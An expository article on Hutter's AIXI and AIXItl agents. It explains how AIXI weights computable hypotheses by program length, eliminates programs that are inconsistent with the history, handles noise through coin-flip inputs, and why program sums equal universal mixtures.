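# AIXI and AIXItl: how universal agents weigh computable hypotheses, and whether wrong ones are discarded

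## What are AIXI and AIXItl, and what is a hypothesis to them?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. At every step, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to those that short programs can express, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, because the definition sums over infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle because it puts a limit *t* on computing time per step and a limit *l* on program length.

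Nobody can build AIXI, but Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offers it as a way to write down exactly what problem an agent has to solve in tasks such as driving a car. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power. It could easily play perfect chess by searching the whole game, but driving would still not be trivial because nobody has written down exactly what problem the driver has to solve.

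The theory of prediction behind AIXI comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in papers of 1964 and 1978 studied how to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. He defined the probability of a sequence, before any data, as the chance that a general-purpose computer fed with random bits produces output beginning with that sequence. In 1978 he proved that predictions made in this way converge on the true probabilities whenever some computable process generates the data. In 2000 Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* joined this theory to decision theory, turning a predictor that only observes into an agent whose actions change what it sees next. A short account followed in December of that year, then the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005 and the chapter of 2007. Hutter, Quarel and Catt describe the current textbook,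 *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, since it is gentler on the prerequisites and adds twenty years of later results.

### The cycle of action and percept

In each cycle *k*, the agent performs an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation *o<sub>k</sub>*, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The cycles run from 1 to *m*, the agent's lifetime, and the sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of rewards over its remaining life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives chess as an example in which rewards are scarce, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. An agent that considered only the next reward would play chess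 badly, because almost every move earns 0.

The 2007 chapter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape under fixed rules. The machines share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent cannot see the environment's inner state and must rely on percepts. A percept may depend on the entire history up to and including the latest action, but not on future actions.

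Most methods of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards) make stronger assumptions than this, for instance that the latest observation contains all that matters for the future. AIXI needs no such assumption. It treats the whole history as the current situation, so no situation ever occurs twice. It therefore cannot learn by counting how often each action led to reward in the same situation, and has to learn through hypotheses instead.

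A hypothesis is a candidate model of the environment, in the form of a program that takes in actions and outputs percepts. Since percepts include rewards, a hypothesis predicts rewards as well as observations. A policy is a program for the agent, which takes in percepts and outputs actions. The literature calls both of them programs, but Hutter's formulas use *q* for environments and *p* for policies. Hypotheses can also take the form of probability distributions over percepts, and the two forms are closely connected.

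### Programs and their weights

To compare all computable hypotheses, AIXI expresses them in one language, as programs for the universal machine *U*. *U* is a fixed computer that can run any program, and each hypothesis is a string of bits with a definite length.

Length matters because data alone never settle which hypothesis to use. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (not the book of the same title), Hutter asks for the next number after 1, 2, 3, 4. Counting gives 5, but the polynomial *i*⁴ − 10*i*³ + 35*i*² − 49*i* + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3, 4 for *i* = 1 to 4, and then gives 29. Hutter cites Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. AIXI combines the two principles by keeping both rules and giving the simpler one more weight.

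The prior weight of a program *q*, its weight before any data, is 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. If the counting rule took 10 bits and the polynomial 30 (invented figures that illustrate the kind of gap to expect), the counting rule would start with about a million times the polynomial's weight.

These weights can behave like probabilities only if their total is at most one, but for an arbitrary set of bit strings the total can be higher. The strings 0 and 1 have weight ½ each, so adding any longer string pushes the total above one. Hutter's definition therefore uses a machine whose programs form a prefix code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. A machine that reads its program bit by bit then needs no end marker to tell when the program is complete.

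With a prefix code, the total is at most one, and coin flips show why. If you flip a fair coin endlessly and write down 0 or 1 each time, the chance that the record starts with 110 is ⅛. For any program, the chance is 2 to the minus the program's length. Because no program is the beginning of another, a record can start with at most one program, so these chances add up to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality. In the four-string example, the sum is exactly one (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛). Without 111, it would be ⅞, and one record in eight would start with no program.

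The choice of universal machine is somewhat arbitrary. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. Hutter regards this dependence as slight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, is more guarded. It notes that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than a nuisance. A constant of 100 bits is negligible given an endless stream of data, but it changes a prior weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

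### From weights to predictions

Adding up the weights of all programs that would have produced a given run of percepts, had the agent taken the given actions, yields the mixture, for which Hutter uses the Greek letter ξ (xi):

$$\xi(o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n \mid a_1\ldots a_n) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The mixture acts as a single predictor. Its probability for the next percept is the value of ξ for the history with that percept added, divided by the value of ξ for the history without it.

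These probabilities can sum to less than one. Suppose the programs that reproduce the history so far have a total weight of 0.20. After the next action, programs with weight 0.12 output percept A and programs with weight 0.05 output percept B. The remaining 0.03 goes to no percept, because it belongs to programs that stop or compute forever without printing anything further. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, defines a semimeasure as an assignment of non-negative numbers that allows this shortfall. The empty history gets at most one, and all the possible continuations of a history together get at most what the history itself had. In an ordinary probability distribution, both amounts are exactly equal to these limits. Solomonoff rescaled his version in 1978 to restore the equality. A program can approximate the unscaled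 numbers from below, a useful property that the rescaled numbers lose.

By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's posterior weight (its weight after the data) equals its prior weight (its weight before the data) times the probability it gave to the data, divided by the sum of the same product over all hypotheses. The rule doesn't specify the prior weights, which AIXI bases on program length.

### The action rule

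In the program form that Hutter gave in 2012, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that outputs exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>* when the universal machine *U* runs it on the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*. Each such program adds its prior weight to the sum, which is the same mixture as before, extended to the agent's whole lifetime. The actions and percepts before cycle *k* are fixed because they have already happened, while those from *k* to *m* are one of many possible futures. The square brackets contain the total reward from that future.

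The alternating operations to the left go through all possible futures. A sum over *o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* averages over the possible percepts in proportion to their weight, and a maximum over an action picks the best choice available at that point. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that achieves the maximum, while the other maxima return only the value achieved. The operations follow the order of time, with later maxima inside earlier sums, because the agent will have seen the earlier percepts when it chooses a later action. Game programs search in a similar way when they alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over percepts instead of assuming an opponent's best reply.

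Hutter assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite lifetime so that the formula is well defined. He also omits the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the total weight of the programs that fit the history. It is the same for every action being compared, so it doesn't affect which one AIXI chooses.

Nowhere does the formula choose a hypothesis. A small invented case shows how much this matters. The agent is in its last cycle and can go left or right, and only three programs fit the history:

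| Program length | Prior weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 3 |

The shortest program has more weight than the other two together, so an agent that used only the most likely hypothesis would go left. AIXI computes ⅛ × 1 = 0.125 for left and (1/16 + 1/32) × 3 ≈ 0.28 for right, and goes right. A hypothesis with little weight can therefore decide the action if it predicts a large enough difference in reward between the actions. So it matters a good deal whether a hypothesis that has predicted poorly keeps a small weight or loses it entirely.

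When more cycles remain, the same calculation accounts for exploration. An action that brings little reward may still produce a percept that distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses, and the later maxima in the formula include the reward AIXI can gain by using that information. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no added bonus for curiosity, because exploratory actions already score well when the information is likely to increase later reward. They lose this advantage once the agent is sure enough of its environment.

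The 2007 chapter also gives the rule in a second form. The agent runs every policy that agrees with its past actions against every environment program that agrees with its past percepts. For each policy, it adds up the future rewards, multiplying each by the prior weight of the environment program that produced it. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. Hutter cites a proof that the two forms always select the same actions. The second form has the advantage of making policies explicit, and AIXItl was developed from it.

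### Three objects with similar names

AIXI sums over all environment programs, whatever their length or running time. In the same chapter, Hutter defines a variant that keeps the weighted sum over hypotheses but includes only those of at most *l* bits that a machine can compute within time *t*. AIXItl instead searches over policies. It runs policy programs of at most *l* bits for at most *t* steps per cycle. Among those proven not to overestimate their expected reward, it takes its action from the one with the highest estimate.

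Hutter's notation makes it easy to confuse AIXItl with the agent that plans with the restricted mixture. In 2000 he wrote AIXItl as AIξ with *t* and *l* as superscripts, and the 2007 chapter uses almost the same symbol for the other agent. A reader of both could easily mistake AIXItl for AIXI with the long and slow hypotheses left out. Because AIXItl is a different agent, what it does with a wrong hypothesis is a separate question.

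### Elimination or gradual loss of weight

The literature describes how AIXI learns in two ways that seem at first to conflict. Directly after presenting the formula in 2012, Hutter writes that AIXI learns by "eliminating" programs once they become inconsistent with the history. On that account, a single wrong output rules out a program, however good its earlier record. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as an agent that updates the probabilities of its hypotheses "in a Bayesian way" as observations come in, and plans with the resulting posterior mixture. That suggests a hypothesis loses probability when it predicts badly and can regain it when it predicts well.

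Hutter contributed to both texts, so a plain mistake in either is unlikely. But suppose a hypothesis gives sunshine a probability of 0.9 and rain 0.1, and it rains. Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 0.1. The action rule can't partly reduce a program's weight in this way, because it keeps a program in the sum if the program outputs the percept that arrived and drops it otherwise.

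## What happens to a program that gets an observation wrong?

For a program that answers every action with one definite percept, elimination and Bayes' rule come to the same thing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a deterministic hypothesis as a probability distribution that gives one sequence of observations probability one and every other sequence probability zero. Its example is a deck of cards in a known order. Given the cards dealt so far, the hypothesis gives the next card in that order probability one and any other card zero. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies a deterministic program's weight by one after a correct output and by zero after a wrong one. Multiplying by zero is elimination. (The hypothesis that gave rain a probability of 0.1 is not deterministic, and noisy data need a separate account.)

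### The consistent set

In his 2007 chapter, Hutter writes this exact-match test as a set. Before the agent acts in cycle *k*, the set is

$$Q_k := \{\,q : U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{k-1}) = o_1r_1\ldots o_{k-1}r_{k-1}\,\}$$

It contains the programs that output exactly the past percepts when the universal machine runs them on the past actions. Hutter calls these programs consistent with the history. AIXI's rule, in the form that compares whole policies, is then

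$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\,\max_{p}\sum_{q\,\in\,Q_k}2^{-\ell(q)}\;V^{pq}_{km}$$

Here *p* runs over the policies that agree with the past actions and take *a<sub>k</sub>* next, and *V<sup>pq</sup><sub>km</sub>* is the total reward that policy *p* collects from program *q* in cycles *k* to *m*. A program outside *Q<sub>k</sub>* does not appear in the sum, so it does not affect the action, however short it is and however much reward it predicts.

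A program has to reproduce the first ten percepts to reproduce the first eleven, so the set of programs consistent with the history in each cycle is a subset of the previous one. A program that outputs a wrong percept in cycle 10 is therefore missing from the set in cycle 11 and in every later cycle, even if it would get the next million percepts right.

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, restricts Epicurus's advice to consistent hypotheses. AIXI keeps even very long, contrived programs as long as they fit the observations, and drops any program, however short, once it fails to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the result as an agent that keeps narrowing the class of possible environments. The class narrows in the sense that the total weight of the remaining programs shrinks. Their number stays infinite,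 because for any history you can write endlessly many programs that print the past percepts from a list and then continue in different, arbitrary ways.

### Four programs over five cycles

Suppose that actions and percepts are single bits and that only four programs exist, with these invented lengths:

- "always 1" (3 bits)
- "repeat the action" (5 bits)
- "negate the action", which answers 1 with 0 and 0 with 1 (5 bits)
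- "repeat the action for three cycles, then always 0", or "switch" for short (6 bits)

Their prior weights are 1/8, 1/32, 1/32 and 1/64, or 8, 2, 2 and 1 in units of 1/64. The agent takes the actions 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and receives the percepts 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The table gives the weights after each cycle in the same units. The last column gives the probability that the mixture assigned to the percept before it arrived, which is the total weight after the cycle divided by the total weight before it.

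| Cycle | Action | Percept | "Always 1" | "Repeat" | "Negate" | "Switch" | Total | Probability of the percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11/13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3/11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Cycle 1 rules out "negate", and cycle 2 rules out "always 1", which started with more than 60 per cent of the weight. "Switch" stops copying the action after cycle 3, but the action in cycle 4 is 0, so "switch" and "repeat" both output 0 and the percept is consistent with both. In cycle 5 the action is 1, so their outputs differ and the percept rules out "switch". If the agent had taken action 1 in cycle 4, "switch" would have been ruled out a cycle earlier.

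The weight of "repeat" never changes. Its share of the total rises from 15 per cent to 67 and then to 100 only because other programs are eliminated. The relative weight of two programs that fit all the percepts so far depends only on their difference in length, so "repeat" and "switch" keep their initial ratio of 2 to 1 until one of them gets a percept wrong.

A program also keeps no weight in AIXI for being nearly right. Over the five cycles, "switch" would have got four percepts right, "always 1" three and "negate" none, yet all three end with a weight of zero. If the percept were a camera image, a program with one wrong pixel would be eliminated just like a program that outputs a blank screen. A similar program may survive, since "always 1, except in cycle 2" gets the percept right in the cycle that eliminates "always 1". But that program is longer and has its own, smaller weight from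 the start.

A program can pass the test and still be false. If "repeat" is the real rule, "switch" was always false, yet it held a third of the weight for three cycles. If the agent considered every program, "repeat" would not be the only one left after cycle 5. "Repeat the action until cycle 1,000, then always 0" fits just as well, and a similar program exists for every later cycle. Some false programs may survive permanently because the agent never takes the action that would show they are wrong.

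The test checks only the percepts, so a program doesn't have to predict the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts together as one sequence. They prove that in an environment where each percept repeats the action, for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the variant's predictor never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept copying the action. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because the program "repeat the action" passes the test whatever the actions are, and so keeps its full weight.

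### Programs that fall silent

A program can also drop out without making a wrong prediction. Suppose a fifth program, also 6 bits long, repeats the action for two cycles and then computes forever without printing anything more. Its two percepts can't match a history of three, so it fails the test in cycle 3, just as "always 1" did. A program that halts after two percepts fails for the same reason.

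Before cycle 3, the fifth program still holds 1/64, next to the 3/64 that "repeat" and "switch" hold together, so a quarter of the mixture's probability goes to neither percept. This is the shortfall that makes the mixture a semimeasure, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) points out that Solomonoff's prior has one after every finite sequence. (No general method can tell a program that will stay silent forever from one that is merely slow, which causes trouble for anyone who wants to compute the weights.)

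In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die in the next cycle. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

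Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the best policy, which it doesn't do in most of reinforcement learning. The silence that follows death always counts as a reward of 0, whatever the scale of the other rewards. Death is the worst outcome if those rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that when all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

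AIXI, which doesn't know its environment, becomes more confident of survival the longer it lives. A program that stops early is discarded once the history is longer than its output, so only programs that kept going remain. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the actions it takes, even in a dangerous environment. Only the agent's own death would count in favour of the hypothesis that the environment is dangerous, and the agent can't learn from that.

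These results use a value formula that counts each reward up to the point where a program stops. The one-line formula for AIXI includes only programs that output a percept in every cycle up to *m*, so if a program halts just before the end, even the rewards it produced earlier are not counted. Martin and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that the two formulas are not equivalent when programs can stop.

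Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question the death reading in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may simply have no further predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The agent then needs a rule for acting under ignorance, and the rule they study assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the two readings give every policy the same value.

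With other rewards, the best action can depend on the reading. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but each time has a ½ chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in cycle *t* are multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. On the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst-case rule assigns a reward of 1 to each missing cycle. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, making it the better policy at 4/3. The paper doesn't settle which reading to use, since it grants that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

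### A limit on the total error

False programs survive at every stage, but there is a limit to how much they can spoil the predictions. Take the case without actions first, and let *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>… be an infinite sequence that some program prints, such as the binary digits of π. Let ξ<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the mixture gives to the true symbol *x<sub>t</sub>* after the symbols before it. The shortfall 1 − ξ<sub>*t*</sub> comes from programs that print a wrong symbol next and from programs that print nothing. In the 2007 chapter, Hutter bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls:

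$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\xi_t)^2\;\le\;-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln\xi_t\;=\;-\frac12\ln\xi(x_{1:\infty})\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

The complexity *K* of the sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Since the sequence never ends, this program need not halt. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) calls this version of the measure monotone complexity.

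The first inequality holds term by term, because (1 − *a*)² is at most −½ ln *a* for any *a* between 0 and 1. The equality holds because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of all the ξ<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole sequence. Finally, this probability is at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, because the shortest program that prints the sequence never makes a mistake, so it never drops out of the sum.

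Actions don't affect the argument, and Hutter calls them "pure spectators". When the agent acts, *K* becomes the length of the shortest program for the true environment, and the bound covers predictions about what follows the actions the agent actually takes. In the four-program example, the shortfalls are 2/13, 8/11, 0, 0 and 1/3, and their squares add up to about 0.66. "Repeat the action" is 5 bits long, so the bound is about 1.73. Hutter adds that no similarly simple bound holds for the rewards an agent collects.

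The *Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a related bound on the sum of the shortfalls without squaring them. This sum is at most the natural logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight, or *K* ln 2 if that hypothesis is a program of *K* bits. For a program of 100 bits, the bound is about 69.

Each time the mixture makes an outright mistake, giving the true symbol a probability of ½ or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears for good. The total weight starts at one or less and can never fall below the true program's 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the mixture can make at most 100 such mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors in a deterministic environment on the order of the sequence's complexity.

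None of this determines when the errors occur. Hutter writes in 2007 that the mixture predicts the digits of π well after "the first few digits", which is more than the bound proves. His 2005 paper is more careful. If the squared shortfalls add up to at most *c*, the shortfall can exceed a level ε at most *c*/ε² times, but the bound doesn't determine at which steps. For example, "print 0 a million times, then 1 forever" is a short program, and if it generates the data, the mixture can assign a probability close to 1 to another 0 just before the first 1 arrives.

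## How can an agent that demands an exact match learn a noisy world?

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a simple law, except that about one in ten, at random, is wrong. A program that encodes only the law fails the exact-match test at the first wrong reading, and its weight drops to zero and stays there. Most measurements contain some noise, so the test seems to reject the hypotheses that a scientist would want to keep.

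*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to Solomonoff's method of prediction, from which AIXI takes its demand for an exact match. The post points out that even a restricted version of the method predicts only from programs that reproduce the data exactly, and people have so much data that finding even one such program is too hard. People instead ignore most of their data and accept models that fit the rest imperfectly. They often do better with a simple model that they know is wrong in places than by overfitting, with a complicated model that fits everything. Finding programs is a problem for anyone who wants to compute AIXI, but the theory has an answer to the problem of noise.

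One forum reader raised the opposite danger, that AIXI would settle on a theory that is too simple and blame every mismatch on faulty sensors or a random generator that sometimes takes over. Twenty extra bits of program length cut a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of a million, and the reader feared that the correct theory might need a million extra bits and never overcome that penalty. The reply was that a hypothesis of the form "simple model plus random errors" must still match the past perfectly, so its program would have to include the exact errors, which count towards its length. Another comment added that even a megabyte of extra complexity stops mattering once the agent has seen a couple of megabytes of data that the simple model can't match.

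The reply is correct about any single program. But many programs contain the same law with different errors, and AIXI adds the weights of all those that fit.

### A noisy law as a machine fed with coin flips

The universal machine in Hutter's formula is a monotone Turing machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define this as a machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape. It moves in only one direction along the input and output tapes, so it can't change what it has printed. The program is the content of the input tape, and the machine can keep reading for as long as it runs. A program can therefore begin with instructions and continue with further bits for the instructions to use.

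For a given history, the sum over programs counts only the part of each program that the machine reads before it has printed the last percept. No program cut off in this way is the beginning of another, so the total weight is still at most one. When the machine reads one bit further, a program of weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup> splits into two programs, each with half that weight, so bits that the machine has not yet read do not reduce its weight.

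The law "always 1" with an error rate of one in four can be written as these instructions: for each observation, read two bits, print 0 if both are 1, and print 1 otherwise. If fair coin flips supply the bits, the machine prints 0 a quarter of the time, and the instructions define a probability distribution over observations, called a stochastic hypothesis. If the bits are written out, the same instructions become a deterministic program with one output. Each way of writing out the bits is called a filling here.

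Now let the observations be 1, 1, 0, 1. The exact-match test applies to each filling separately:

| Observation | Possible fillings | Fillings that fit | Surviving share | Probability under the noisy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | ¾ |
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 9/16 | ¾ × ¾ |
| 0 | 64 | 9 | 9/64 | ¾ × ¾ × ¼ |
| 1 | 256 | 27 | 27/256 | ¾ × ¾ × ¼ × ¾ |

Before the third observation, each of the 9 surviving fillings can continue in four ways, which makes 36. The third observation is 0, which eliminates the 27 that print 1 and leaves the 9 that print 0. Each filling either passes or fails outright, yet the total weight of the noisy law falls to a quarter of what it was, exactly as Bayes' rule requires for an event with probability ¼.

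The last two columns agree for any machine and any data. The share of fillings that make a machine *T* print *x* is the same thing as the probability that *T* prints *x* when coin flips supply its input. Wood and colleagues write this probability as

$$\lambda_T(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *x*\* stands for any output that begins with *x*, and the sum counts programs only as far as needed, as above.

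### One hundred observations with ten errors

Suppose a law predicts 100 one-bit observations and gets 10 of them wrong. A noisy version of the law has an error rate of 10 per cent. A machine can produce this rate from fair coin flips by treating them as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and making an error if the number is below 0.1. It can stop reading flips as soon as it can tell whether the number is below 0.1. The decimal 0.1 begins 0.00011 in binary, so if the first flip is 1, the machine makes no error and needs no more flips. On average it needs two flips per observation.

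A typical filling that reproduces the 100 observations is therefore about 200 bits long, twice the length of the data. Judged by a single filling, the noisy law looks hopeless. But so many fillings fit that their combined share is

$$0.9^{90}\times 0.1^{10}\;\approx\;2^{-46.9}$$

Other hypotheses assign different probabilities to the same data:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the 100 observations |
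|---|---|
| The law without errors | 0 |
| The law with a 10% error rate | 2<sup>−46.9</sup> |
| The law with a 1% error rate | 2<sup>−67.7</sup> |
| A fair coin for every observation | 2<sup>−100</sup> |

The law without errors loses all its weight after the first mistake. The version with a 1 per cent error rate stays in the mixture even though its rate is wrong, but the data shrink its weight nearly two million times more than that of the 10 per cent version. The coin hypothesis needs only very short instructions, but the 10 per cent version still ends up with more weight as long as its instructions are at most 53 bits longer.

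The forum reply had the errors written into the program, and this works too. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to place 10 errors among 100 observations, so a number of about 44 bits picks out the right one, once the program knows that there are 10. Stating how many errors there are, from 0 to 100, takes another 6.7 bits, for a total of 50.6. This looks slightly worse than 46.9, but the noisy law in the table also has to state its error rate in its instructions. A noisy law that leaves the rate open, and averages evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, gives the observations the probability

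$$\int_0^1\theta^{10}(1-\theta)^{90}\,d\theta\;=\;\frac{10!\,90!}{101!}\;=\;\frac{1}{101\binom{100}{10}}\;\approx\;2^{-50.6}$$

which matches the cost of the list exactly. Listing the errors and assigning them a probability are two ways of keeping the same account.

The hypothesis "the law, with these ten exceptions" implies that there will be no more errors, so the next error eliminates it. The same error reduces the noisy law's weight by only a factor of ten.

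The same arithmetic shows that AIXI would not indefinitely blame its sensors for errors that a longer theory can predict. Suppose that a simple theory has to treat 10 per cent of the observations as random errors, and that a theory a million bits longer predicts all of them. The simple theory loses about 0.47 bits per observation relative to the longer one, so its advantage is gone after roughly 2.1 million observations. If the errors are random, a longer theory cannot be expected to predict them, and the simple theory keeps its lead. Noise that all hypotheses treat as random multiplies their weights by the same factor and leaves their relative weights unchanged, so AIXI does not need to ignore the noisy part of its data as people do.

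### Why the two sums are equal

The noisy law is one machine among infinitely many, and the general result covers all of them. Solomonoff's 1964 prior is a sum over programs. In 1970 Zvonkin and Levin published a different construction, the universal mixture, which is a weighted sum over probability distributions. It includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one whose values a program can approximate from below, with no way to know how close the approximation is. Theorists knew that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor, and textbooks often used them interchangeably. In 2011 Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors. They write *M* for the sum over programs and ξ for the weighted sum over semimeasures.

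The proof uses a correspondence between monotone machines and lower semicomputable semimeasures. Every monotone machine, when fed coin flips, produces such a semimeasure. Conversely, for every such semimeasure ν there is a monotone machine *T* with λ<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*) = ν(*x*) for every non-empty string *x*. The paper takes this result, with a small correction, from Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity.

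The proof also uses the structure of the universal machine. Number all monotone machines *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>3</sub> and so on, and give each number *i* a header *I*(*i*), a bit string chosen so that no header is the beginning of another. When the universal machine *U* reads *I*(*i*) followed by *p*, it does what *T<sub>i</sub>* would do with *p*. Every program that makes *U* print anything has this form. Then, for any non-empty string *x*,

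$$\begin{aligned}
M(x)&=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)}\\
&=\sum_i\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(I(i)p)=x*}2^{-\ell(I(i)p)}\\
&=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}\\
&=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the exact-match test, and the next line groups the passing programs by header. Each program has exactly one header, so the grouping counts each passing program once.

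In the third line, the weight splits into two factors because the length of *I*(*i*)*p* is the header's length plus *p*'s. The header's factor is the same for all programs in its group, so it can move in front of the inner sum. The condition on *U* becomes a condition on *T<sub>i</sub>* by the definition of *U*.

The remaining part of the inner sum is λ<sub>*T<sub>i</sub>*</sub>(*x*), the share of coin-flip inputs on which *T<sub>i</sub>* prints *x*. The last line is therefore a weighted sum of probabilities. The weights are positive and, by Kraft's inequality, add up to at most one. The machines produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the sum includes them all, and *M* is a universal mixture.

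The two lines account for the errors differently. In the top line, the random bits are part of the program and make it longer. In the bottom line, only the header sets the prior weight, and the random bits are counted in the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data.

For the converse, the proof starts from any universal mixture with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and builds a universal machine to match. A program can approximate each weight from below, and the proof breaks the weight into powers of two as the approximation rises. A weight of 3/8, for example, might arrive as 1/4 and then 1/8. A standard result, the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, supplies a header for each of these pieces, here one of two bits and one of three bits, without any header being the beginning of another. The new machine runs *T<sub>i</sub>* whenever it reads one of the headers for *i*. The headers for *i* then have a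 total weight of *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the new machine's sum over programs equals the mixture for every non-empty string. (The empty string is an exception, because *M* always gives it probability one, while a universal mixture gives it less.)

Although the two classes are identical, a natural choice of weights need not fit every universal machine. In 2009 Hutter wrote that Solomonoff's prior equals the mixture that gives each semimeasure ν the weight 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. By the theorem, this is exactly true for some universal machine, but for an arbitrary one the prior and the mixture agree only up to a constant factor.

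Agreeing with every universal mixture up to a constant factor is weaker than being one, as Wood and colleagues show. Solomonoff's prior has an unavoidable shortfall after every string, because some programs copy another program's output up to a given length and then stop. They construct a semimeasure that gives each possible first bit a probability of exactly ½, leaving no shortfall there, and otherwise follows a universal prior. It stays within a constant factor of every universal mixture but is not one itself. A constant factor is enough for predictions to converge on the truth.

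### When the agent acts

The theorem is about sequences without actions, while AIXI's hypotheses take actions as input. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes such a hypothesis as a function that turns a sequence of actions into a semimeasure over percepts.

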